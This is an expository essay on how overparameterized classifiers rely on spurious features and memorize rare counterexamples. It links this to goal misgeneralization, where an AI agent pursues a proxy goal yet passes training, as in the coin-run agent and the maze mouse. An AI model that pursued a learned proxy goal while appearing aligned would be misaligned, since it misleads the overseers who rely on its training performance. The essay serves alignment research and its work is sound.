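# What memorized counterexamples in image classifiers suggest about proxy goals in large AI systems

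## Spurious features, proxy goals and the question that joins them

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that accompanies the correct answer in most of the training data but does not determine it. The usual example is the background of a photograph. Gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water, so a program learning to tell water birds from land birds can get most pictures right from the background alone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, describe a similar problem with goals. A system can do well throughout training while pursuing something that coincides with the intended goal only most of the time.

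Research on image classifiers has found that a large classifier can label every training picture correctly by relying on the background and memorizing the few pictures in which the background is misleading. If an AI agent or a language model learns a goal in a similar way, then perfect performance in training is weak evidence about which goal it has learned, even if the training included situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior.

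### Birds and backgrounds

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies the classifier problem on two sets of images. Researchers made the first, Waterbirds, by placing birds from one photo collection on scenes from another. The classifier must label each picture "waterbird" or "landbird", and most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature, meaning the property of the input that determines the correct label, and the background is the spurious feature. In the second, a collection of celebrity portraits called CelebA, the label is hair color (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people in the collection are men.

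Crossing the label with the spurious feature gives four groups. In Waterbirds they are waterbirds on water, landbirds on land, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The groups in which bird and background agree are the majority groups. The groups in which they disagree are the minority groups, and the pictures in them are counterexamples to the rule "water means waterbird". A classifier that follows this rule has a low error rate on average simply because counterexamples are rare, though it gets nearly every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore score a classifier *w* by its worst-group error:

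$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \Pr[\,w \text{ mislabels } x \mid x \text{ belongs to group } g\,]$$

In words, they compute the error rate within each group and keep the highest.

A model is overparameterized when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Such a model can interpolate the training data, meaning it fits every example exactly, including the counterexamples, so its training error is zero. The training error then can't be used to tell whether the model relies on the bird or the background, because a model that relies on the background can still get the counterexamples right by memorizing them. A model memorizes a training example if it fits that example through peculiar details, such as a certain branch or a pattern of noise in the pixels, that don't help with new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues use the word informally. They infer memorization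 from the fact that their large models label all the minority pictures in the training set correctly but do badly on new pictures from the same groups.

Memorization by itself does not make a classifier bad. A classifier that relies on the bird might also have to memorize the pictures in which the bird is blurred or half hidden. So at least two very different models can reach zero training error, one that uses the bird and memorizes the hard cases, and another that uses the background and memorizes the minority groups. Since both fit the training data, the result depends on the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a model and its training method settle on one solution among the many that fit. The overparameterized models that Sagawa and colleagues studied tended to rely on the background.

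*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common behavior in neural networks, which often learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorize the exceptions. It argues that further training does not fix this because, once memorization has brought the training loss to zero, nothing pushes the network toward a pattern that holds for every group.

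### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts an agent's behavior so that the agent collects more reward. The designers choose the reward to express what they want, but the agent's behavior in a new environment depends on what it has learned, which may differ from what they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but collects little reward, because it appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. Their best-known agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call the reward the designers chose the "intended objective" and the one the agent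 appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". The terms "intended goal" and "proxy goal" mean much the same, respectively, and carry over more easily from games to language models.

The word "appears" matters in this definition. Langosco and colleagues make it precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the system produces. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function *R*. The other treats it as a "device" *d*, a fixed mapping from situations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over its candidates, with prior weights η:

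$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the trajectories it produces there are, on average, more probable under a model of agents pursuing goals than under a model of devices that follow a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. This definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal explicitly. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers mostly judge from behavior.

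*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal even though its designers specified the right one. The program can be a language model as well as a game-playing agent.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of capability, in which the system performs badly under new conditions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, show why the distinction matters with the example of an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts what will happen next and one that scores how good each outcome is. Better predictions will make the agent more competent in new places. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome, so a change that improves generalization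 in the ordinary sense can do harm.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by scoring the unwanted behavior with the training reward. The behavior scores high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized, since the agent is then pursuing something the training reward does not favor. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that both can happen in one system, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and what the system learns from it also generalizes badly.

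The word "proxy" can be confusing here because many writers use it for the objective that designers train on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, for instance, call the loss function and training data a proxy, and they see the alignment problem as the gap between that proxy and what the designers want. In goal misgeneralization, a proxy goal is one the system has learned, and the designers' reward may be faultless.

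### The parallel in print

Several researchers have already compared spurious features with proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can resemble the problem of unreliable features in supervised learning, since both involve competent behavior that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. The one difference they see is that in reinforcement learning we can formally separate capabilities from goals (roughly, understanding how the environment works from understanding what earns reward), whereas in a classifier the two are hard to separate.

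Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning, a general name for reliance on easy cues that stop working under new conditions. They see the emphasis as shifting from shortcut policies to shortcut reward functions. The difference matters because a shortcut policy ties an action to a cue, whereas a shortcut reward function gives the agent a wrong goal, which a capable agent can reach even from situations it has never seen.

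The comparison has become more frequent in 2026. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek objects of a given color and shape in mazes. The more salient features drove what the agents pursued in mazes with other objects, which Brown and Young relate to earlier work on shortcuts and spurious correlations. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to pick a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt, whether or not the task called for it. This looks closer to a shortcut policy than to a wrong goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to treat alignment as a generalization problem, and an early example they use is a cow detector that relies on grassy fields and misses cows on sand.

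All of this concerns reliance on a misleading feature. In the classifier experiments, the model also fits the counterexamples one by one while still relying on that feature. Large AI systems may do the same with proxy goals, but this is a hypothesis that no known study has tested as a whole.

### What would have to be true

We can state the hypothesis exactly using a maze example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse searches for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A layout with the cheese in the corner gives no training signal against the proxy, because every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese. A layout with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing situation, because a mouse that pursues the corner as well as possible can still do badly on the intended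 goal. Formally, a situation is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable return on the intended goal by more than a constant *C*. These layouts correspond to the images of waterbirds on land.

The proxy can survive training in several ways. If the cheese is in the corner in every training layout, going to the corner always works, as it did for the agent with the coin. If the cheese is elsewhere in a few layouts, the mouse may still run to the corner in those and lose so little reward overall that training appears to have succeeded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze this possibility, and checking the rare layouts separately would reveal the failures. Under the memorization hypothesis, the mouse has learned to go to the corner but still finds the cheese in every training layout, because it has stored a response for each exception. In a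 new maze with the cheese in the middle, it heads for the corner.

If few training situations separate the intended goal from a proxy, could a large model behave well in all of them and still have learned the proxy? This could happen only if the model can memorize those situations, its inductive bias favors the proxy with memorized exceptions over the intended goal, and the exceptions do not generalize.

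Memorization requires spare capacity and training that fits each rare situation closely. A classifier only has to attach one label to one picture, while the mouse would have to attach a whole sequence of correct moves to one layout. Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to produce memorized action sequences when the training environment lacks variety, but they raise this as an obstacle to robust capabilities, since such an agent fails as soon as the environment changes. The hypothesis requires a more awkward mixture, in which navigation and pursuit of the corner generalize but good behavior in the odd layouts does not. It also requires the reward to be right in those layouts, or there would be no correct behavior to memorize. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same assumption and observe that work on spurious correlations does too, though they allow that real reward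 functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

The ability to memorize exceptions may not be enough to make a system learn the proxy. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that their models have an inductive bias toward memorizing as few examples as possible, so they rely on the spurious feature when relying on the core feature would leave more examples to memorize. It is less clear that this applies to the mouse. If the cheese is in plain view in every layout, pursuing it requires no exceptions, and a bias toward fewer exceptions would favor the intended goal. The proxy would then need some other advantage. Langosco and colleagues propose that a proxy may use features that are simpler or suit the network better, or that it may be denser than the intended goal, so that the agent gets feedback on it more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization is possible under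 standard training if situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, but they deliberately do not model the inductive bias that would make it likely.

Suppose the mouse, having trained on a few odd layouts, also finds the cheese in new odd layouts. It has then learned something like "go to the corner unless the cheese is somewhere else", which is the intended goal in different words. Its good behavior counts as a memorized exception only if it is limited to the particular layouts in the training set. Intermediate cases are possible, since a stored response might carry over to near copies of a training layout and fail on anything less similar. To find out which has happened, a researcher has to test the mouse in new layouts where the cheese is not in the corner, as Sagawa and colleagues tested their classifiers on new pictures, because a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse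 that wants the corner but has memorized the exceptions make the same moves on the training layouts.

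## How a large classifier fits rare counterexamples without learning the rule

Memorization takes spare capacity, so Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes, from ones too small to fit all the training pictures to heavily overparameterized ones. They then measured how often each classifier mislabeled new pictures from each group.

In their main experiments they used reweighting, a common remedy for neglected groups, which counts minority examples more heavily in the training loss. If $\hat p_g$ is the share of the *n* training examples that belong to group *g*, they minimized

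$$\hat R_{\mathrm{rw}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i)$$

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Each of the four groups then has the same total weight. The smallest group (blond men in CelebA, waterbirds on land in Waterbirds) makes up only about 1% of the training pictures, so each picture in it counts roughly 25 times as much as the average picture. A classifier that uses only the background now has a high training loss, unless it memorizes.

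### Larger models, worse errors on rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues trained ten-layer image networks on CelebA, varying the width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed, pretrained image network through 1 to 10,000 random projections and trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the results.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
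|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network (width 1) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training pictures | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training pictures | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both datasets. Someone who chose a model by its average test accuracy or its training accuracy would therefore choose one that does badly on the rare groups.

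Reweighting helped only in models that could not fit all the training data, and small size alone did not solve the problem. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, although the best average errors were 4.6% and 4.2%. In slides on the same work, they report that one Waterbirds classifier mislabels 3% of pictures on average, but 40% of waterbirds on land and only 0.4% of landbirds on land.

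The small models also show that the pictures contain a pattern that works for all four groups. The large models could have learned this pattern and memorized only the pictures the small models get wrong, but they did not.

Sagawa and colleagues infer memorization from the errors on new pictures, but Bayat and colleagues looked for it more directly. For each training picture in Waterbirds, they estimated a self-influence score, which is the probability a model gives to the picture's correct label when trained with that picture minus the probability when trained without it. A high score means that the model needed to see that picture to get it right. Under ordinary training, the minority pictures had higher scores than the majority pictures. The scores are approximations, since retraining a network once for every picture would take too much computation, but they support the same conclusion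 as the test errors.

### A large majority and a cleaner spurious feature

Real pictures differ in many ways besides bird and background, so Sagawa and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they could control both features. Each of its 3,000 training points has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, each either +1 or −1. Points where *a* equals *y* form the majority, and the rest form the minority. The classifier's only inputs are 100 core features, each equal to *y* plus random noise, and 100 spurious features, each equal to *a* plus random noise. In the standard version, 90% of the points belong to the majority, and the noise has variance 100 in the core features and 1 in the spurious ones.

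This experiment reproduced the results seen with images. With reweighting, a model too small to fit the data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models leveled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the spurious features uninformative by centering them on zero, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error, and a large model did best on the worst group.

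They then varied the share of majority points and the ratio of the noise variance in the core features to that in the spurious features. This ratio measures how much more cleanly the spurious features reveal *a* than the core features reveal *y*. Large models did worse than small ones on the rare groups only when both the share and the ratio were high enough. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. As the majority grew, increasing model size began to raise that error, and the effect got larger. Small models did better than large ones only if the ratio was at least about 1.

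Both effects fit the bias toward few exceptions that Sagawa and colleagues suggest. In the artificial data, we can count how many points each rule would leave to memorize. The average of the 100 core features equals *y* plus noise of variance 1, so it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rule that uses only the core features therefore gets about 476 of the 3,000 training points wrong. The average of the spurious features has noise of variance 0.01 and almost never gives the wrong sign for *a*, so a rule that uses only the spurious features gets the 300 minority points and almost no others wrong, which leaves fewer points to memorize than the core rule does.

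When the groups are equal in size, the core rule still misclassifies about 476 points, while the spurious rule misclassifies 1,500. The spurious rule makes fewer errors as long as the minority makes up less than about 16% of the data.

This illustration only counts errors. It ignores margins, meaning how far each point lies on the right or wrong side, though badly wrong points are harder to correct than slightly wrong ones. It also compares rules that each use one kind of feature, while a classifier can use both. The combined rule that makes the fewest errors on average follows the spurious features unless the core average points the other way by more than about 1.1. By the same kind of calculation, even this rule errs on about 210 training points, including about 162 of the 300 minority points, which is more than half of the minority.

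### Why memorizing has a price

A training algorithm does not count exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues show, however, that in a linear classifier it ends up doing something close to that. They simplify the artificial data to one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features:

$$x=[\,x_{\mathrm{core}},\,x_{\mathrm{spu}},\,x_{\mathrm{noise}}\,],\qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N}I_N\right)$$

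The noise features are unrelated to the label and the spurious attribute. They represent the branch or pixel pattern that occurs in only one picture, and they let the classifier memorize individual training points. When *N* is large, the noise vectors of any two points are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. The classifier can therefore change its output for one training point by putting weight along that point's noise vector, with almost no effect on its output for any other point.

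The classifier predicts the sign of *w*·*x*. The margin of a training point is *y*(*w*·*x*), which is positive if the prediction is correct. With enough noise features the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some *w* gives every point a positive margin. Many such *w* exist, and they treat new points very differently. Earlier mathematical work on logistic regression showed which of them gradient descent approaches if it runs for long enough. Up to scale, it is the one with the smallest norm among all that give every training point a margin of at least 1:

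$$\min_{w}\ \|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^{(i)}\big(w\cdot x^{(i)}\big)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

Sagawa and colleagues call this solution the minimum-norm separator. It is also called the max-margin classifier because, when all separators are rescaled to length 1, it has the largest minimum margin. The inductive bias in this setting is a preference for small weights, so the solution depends on how large the weights must be for each way of fitting the data.

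To memorize point *i*, the classifier adds $\alpha^{(i)}x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$ to its weights, which changes the output for that point by about $\alpha^{(i)}\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. Raising the point's margin by *c* requires a coefficient of size $c/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ and increases the squared norm of the weights by about $c^2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, these increases add up across points, so raising the margins of twice as many points by *c* increases the squared norm by about twice as much.

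Now suppose that the classifier uses the spurious feature and ignores the core feature. In the proof, Sagawa and colleagues give the spurious feature a weight of 1.3125. They assume so little noise in this feature that its value is very likely to lie within 0.2 of *a* at every training point. Each majority point then gets a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 without any memorization. The margin of a minority point can be as low as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575. Memorization adds 2.61 to each of them, which brings them just above 1. The total cost is

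$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|_2^2\ \lesssim\ 1.7+6.8\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority points. The majority can grow without limit and the cost stays the same, because the spurious feature fits all majority points with a single weight.

If the classifier uses the core feature and ignores the spurious one, noise puts some points from every group on the wrong side. For noise variance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}$ the fraction is Φ(−1/σ_core), which is again about 16% when the variance is 1 and more when it is higher. The classifier has to memorize all of these, and a larger weight on the core feature would only push them further onto the wrong side. The number of such points grows with the whole training set, and so does the norm:

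$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|_2^2\ \ge\ \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

for some positive constant $\gamma_3$. If the minority is a small enough part of the data, the spurious feature with memorized exceptions has a smaller norm than any separator that uses only the core feature.

These two kinds of separator are extremes, and the minimum-norm separator may use both features, so the full proof covers every case. It first shows that the minimum-norm separator can memorize at most 1 in 200 majority points, since memorizing more would give it a larger norm than the spurious solution. It then shows that a separator that memorizes so few must rely on the spurious feature, because the core feature alone would leave too many majority points on the wrong side.

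The resulting theorem has strong conditions. The majority must be at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, the minority must contain at least 100 points, the core feature must have noise variance of at least 1, and the spurious feature must be almost free of noise. Then, with enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, the classifier cannot memorize the minority points, and the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 on the same kind of data. Sagawa and colleagues prove this second bound for an imbalance of exactly 2,000 to 1, a spurious feature with no noise, and a dataset that grows without limit. The imbalance is far greater than in the two image datasets, so the theorem shows only that the mechanism is possible. The evidence that it operates at a majority of 90% comes from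 the simulations.

### Why extra weight on the minority stops helping

The argument so far has not mentioned the weights in the reweighted loss, because in this setting they drop out. The logistic loss on a point with margin *m* is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) once *m* is large. Giving the point an extra weight *v* turns this into

$$v\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln v)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the point's margin by ln *v*. For a weight of 100 this is about 4.6. If the data are separable, gradient descent can always reduce the loss further by scaling up all the weights of the classifier, and every margin grows without limit. A fixed handicap of 4.6 matters when margins are around 5, but not when they are around 500. In the limit, the direction of *w* depends only on which points have the smallest margins, and it is the same max-margin direction with reweighting as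 without.

Bayat and colleagues illustrate this with 100 points in two dimensions, where they reduced the weight of half the points in one class to a tenth. The weight vector took a different path early in training but converged to the same max-margin direction as with equal weights. Reweighting therefore has an effect early in training, which stopping early can preserve.

A model too small to separate the data misclassifies some training points. The loss on those points does not vanish, so the weights assigned to them continue to matter. Strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect in a large model because it stops the margins from growing. Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error, and the models no longer fitted the training data perfectly. On CelebA, a small model was still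 best for the rare groups. Subsampling works differently, changing the max-margin solution by removing majority points.

The proof that the weights drop out applies to linear classifiers. The CelebA networks are not linear, but their results are consistent with its conclusion. The large reweighted networks did no better on blond men than networks trained without reweighting, although reweighting made blond men count far more in the loss.

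### When the core feature is perfect

The account based on counting exceptions works only if the core feature is noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, object that models also rely on spurious features when the core feature completely determines the label, as an animal's shape does. In the artificial data above, the best rule on average uses both features, so it is unsurprising that a classifier does too. If the core feature is perfect, the best rule ignores the spurious one and leaves no exceptions to memorize.

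Sagawa and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover a core feature that is perfect but more complex, and that such a feature might also lead a network to rely on the spurious one. This weakens the possible reply that the features a network extracts from a picture may still be noisy when the picture itself settles the label.

Bayat and colleagues study a case of this kind. Each input consists of three parts:

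$$x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

Here $x_y$ is a core feature that follows the label, $x_a$ is a spurious feature that follows the attribute *a*, and ε is a vector of *d* example-specific noise features with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The factor γ makes the spurious feature larger than the core feature, so the model learns to use the spurious feature faster. In the paper's demonstration, γ is 5, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training data, and the core feature always agrees with the label.

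The effect of γ is visible in the first step of training, when all points have about the same loss. Nagarajan and colleagues show that gradient descent then changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average product of that feature and the label. This average is 1 for the core feature and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious feature. The spurious weight therefore grows four times as fast, and because the spurious feature is also five times as large, its contribution to the output grows twenty times as fast.

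Bayat and colleagues trained a classifier on this data with and without the example-specific features. In both cases it first learned the spurious feature and labeled the majority correctly. Without the example-specific features, it could reduce the remaining loss on the minority only by relying more on the core feature, and it ended up classifying new examples from all groups correctly. When the example-specific features were present, it removed that loss by memorizing the minority examples by their noise, and it failed on new minority examples.

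Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem for linear classifiers. In the limit of a large dataset and vanishing regularization, the classifier labels all training points correctly, whether or not the example-specific noise shrinks to zero. If the noise does shrink to zero, the classifier also labels new points correctly. They conclude that it instead outputs the spurious attribute on new points, with probability approaching 1, if the noise stays above zero, its dimension *d* is much larger than log *n*, and γ is much larger than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where *m* is the number of majority points. The proof treats both the core and the spurious feature as free of noise, so the core feature predicts the label perfectly in this setting.

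For the case with example-specific noise, the proof relies on a theorem with narrower conditions, from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The theorem requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the data, whereas Bayat and colleagues require only a majority of just over half. It also requires the number of noise features to grow with the number of minority points, not just with log *n*. This second condition is hard to drop, since a linear classifier with far fewer noise features than counterexamples may be unable to memorize them. The conclusion is safest where the narrower conditions also hold.

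A rough calculation in the setting of Puli and colleagues shows how a perfect feature can lose. The core feature equals *y*, the spurious feature equals *B* times *a*, and about *d* noise features have variance 1. With the core feature alone, a weight of 1 gives every training point a margin of exactly 1, so the squared norm is 1 and there are no exceptions. With the spurious feature alone, a weight of 1/*B* gives every majority point a margin of 1 and each of the *k* minority points a margin of −1. Memorization must add 2 to each of these. Since the noise vectors have a squared length of about *d*, this costs 4/*d* per point, and the total is

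$$\|w\|_2^2\approx\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}$$

For *B* = 10, 100 minority points and 10,000 noise features, the total is 0.05, a twentieth of what using the core feature requires. (The calculation treats the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, which is nearly true when *d* is much larger than *k*.) So the smallest-norm solution can have 100 exceptions even though a solution with none exists. Memorizing adds little to the norm because each example has so much noise of its own, and using the spurious feature adds little because that feature is large.

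The proof by Puli and colleagues makes the same trade-off precise. Weights built from the noise of the minority points raise the margins of those points in proportion to *d*, but change the margins of the majority points only at random and in proportion to √*d*. With enough noise features, the classifier can fit the minority points without misclassifying the majority points. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, and that its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%.

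Memorization can become a problem even when a model has fewer parameters than training examples, although the size experiments could be read as suggesting otherwise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 input dimensions on 1,000 examples, with *B* = 10 and a majority of 90%. It reached 100% training accuracy. On new data it was correct for about 90% of majority examples and about 30% of minority examples. On a test set in which the spurious correlation was reversed, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had too few parameters to memorize 1,000 examples through noise alone, but the core feature made the data separable and there were only about 100 counterexamples to fit. The model's capacity to memorize has to be large only relative to the number of exceptions.

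Puli and colleagues found further evidence that the preference for large margins is responsible when they changed the loss to push all margins toward the same value. The new loss penalizes the spurious solution, which gives majority points larger margins than minority points. They proved that a linear classifier with equal margins on all training points uses only the core feature when there are fewer dimensions than examples. In the same artificial task, the new loss brought test accuracy close to 100%.

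### Two further ways in which imbalance matters

Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without making the spurious feature larger than the core feature. They observe that when a linear classifier separates handwritten digits using only core features, the norm it needs grows with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples near the boundary, but they take the growth as given.

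Let $\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|$ be the norm needed to fit the whole training set with core features alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the norm needed to fit only the minority. Since the minority is small, the second norm is much smaller than the first. The classifier can then save weight by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for the minority. For a spurious feature with values ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight it receives satisfies

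$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|}}\ \le\ w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1$$

If fitting the minority takes a hundredth of the norm needed for the whole set, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. If both take nearly the same norm, it is close to zero. This difference in norms is called a geometric skew. As in the argument by Sagawa and colleagues, fitting a few exceptions is easier than fitting everything by the core features. Here, though, the core features separate all the data, and the exceptions are easier to fit because they take less weight.

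They also find a problem that involves no memorization. Suppose every input consists only of a core feature that perfectly predicts the label and a spurious feature, so there are just four possible points. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. But gradient descent gives it some weight in the first steps, because it agrees with the label more often than not, and then removes that weight very slowly. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so halving the ratio that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

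To test for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every picture appeared once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Copies add no new points to fit, so the max-margin solution stays the same. The networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature, both with handwritten digits and with small photographs of objects. A strong correlation can thus make a model rely on a spurious feature even when memorization gives that feature no advantage.

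These results suggest another reason the mouse that searches for cheese might learn to head for the corner instead. Cheese in plain view resembles a perfect core feature, but the mouse might still learn the proxy if training picks it up sooner and the network needs little capacity to memorize what to do in the few layouts where the cheese is elsewhere. This is an inference by analogy, since the proofs cover linear classifiers that assign one label to each input, not agents that navigate a maze.

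## When model size and pretraining make the problem worse or better

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger classifiers did worse on rare groups when the loss gave those groups extra weight. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. These results therefore don't show that larger models in general memorize more and generalize worse, and later work on classifiers has disputed whether size does harm at all.

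### Larger models without reweighting

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on four tasks using the plain average loss, which requires no group labels. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. The CelebA hair-color task has 162,770, of which 1,387 show blond men. In another CelebA task, the classifier predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is earrings. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which usually goes with a contradiction.

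The experiments varied the depth or width of networks within each family (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet for pictures, BERT for sentences). Some networks started from random weights and others from pretrained weights, learned earlier on a larger, general dataset. Size made almost no difference to worst-group error in networks that started from random weights. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained ResNet lowered worst-group error by about 18%.

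Larger models did no harm in Pham and colleagues' experiments, but worst-group accuracy was still well below the published results they compare against. Those results are for group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on whichever group is worst. Pham and colleagues' models reached 39.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO, 58.4% compared with 88.3% on CelebA hair color, and 67.5% compared with 77.7% on MultiNLI. They trained until average training accuracy was at or near 100%, so most of their models had probably fitted the counterexamples and still failed on new ones. Their results are evidence against the claim that memorization gets worse with size, but they don't show that memorization doesn't happen.

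Both sets of findings can be true because the small models were trained differently. Reweighting makes a small model learn something that works for the rare groups. A larger model can memorize the rare examples instead and lose that advantage. On Waterbirds, its worst-group error rises to about the level that Sagawa and colleagues found at every size without reweighting. A small model trained on the average loss does best by following the majority, so it has no such advantage to lose.

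The two studies also enlarged their models in different ways. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues added random projections after a fixed pretrained network, which gave the classifier more capacity to memorize but no better features for recognizing the bird. Pham and colleagues mostly compared networks that differed throughout, so a larger pretrained network could also have better features. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-projection experiment without reweighting, the worst-group error fell as the number of projections grew, then stayed at around 50%.

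In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of different sizes while balancing the classes, which Pham and colleagues had not studied. Balancing classes, for instance blond and non-blond, requires no knowledge of the groups. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable balancing method. Two common methods are to sample the smaller class more often and to weight it more heavily in the loss. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the classifier labels as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs with either method and ended no higher than without balancing.

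LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the rarest group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because each of its examples counted so many times. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse, but on Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy because it also removed many of the few landbirds on water. Giving rare examples extra weight can therefore fail with pretrained networks too if training goes on long enough, though larger networks usually help when the balancing method suits the data.

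### Regularization and overparameterization in regression

A mathematical analysis from 2025 helps explain why size can make so little difference under the ordinary loss. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a model that predicts a number. Each input consists of a core part *x* and a spurious part *y*, each with *d* dimensions, and the label *g* depends only on *x*, plus some noise. They measure reliance on the spurious part by swapping in an unrelated core part $\tilde x$ and checking whether the output still follows the original label:

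$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, y),\,g\big)$$

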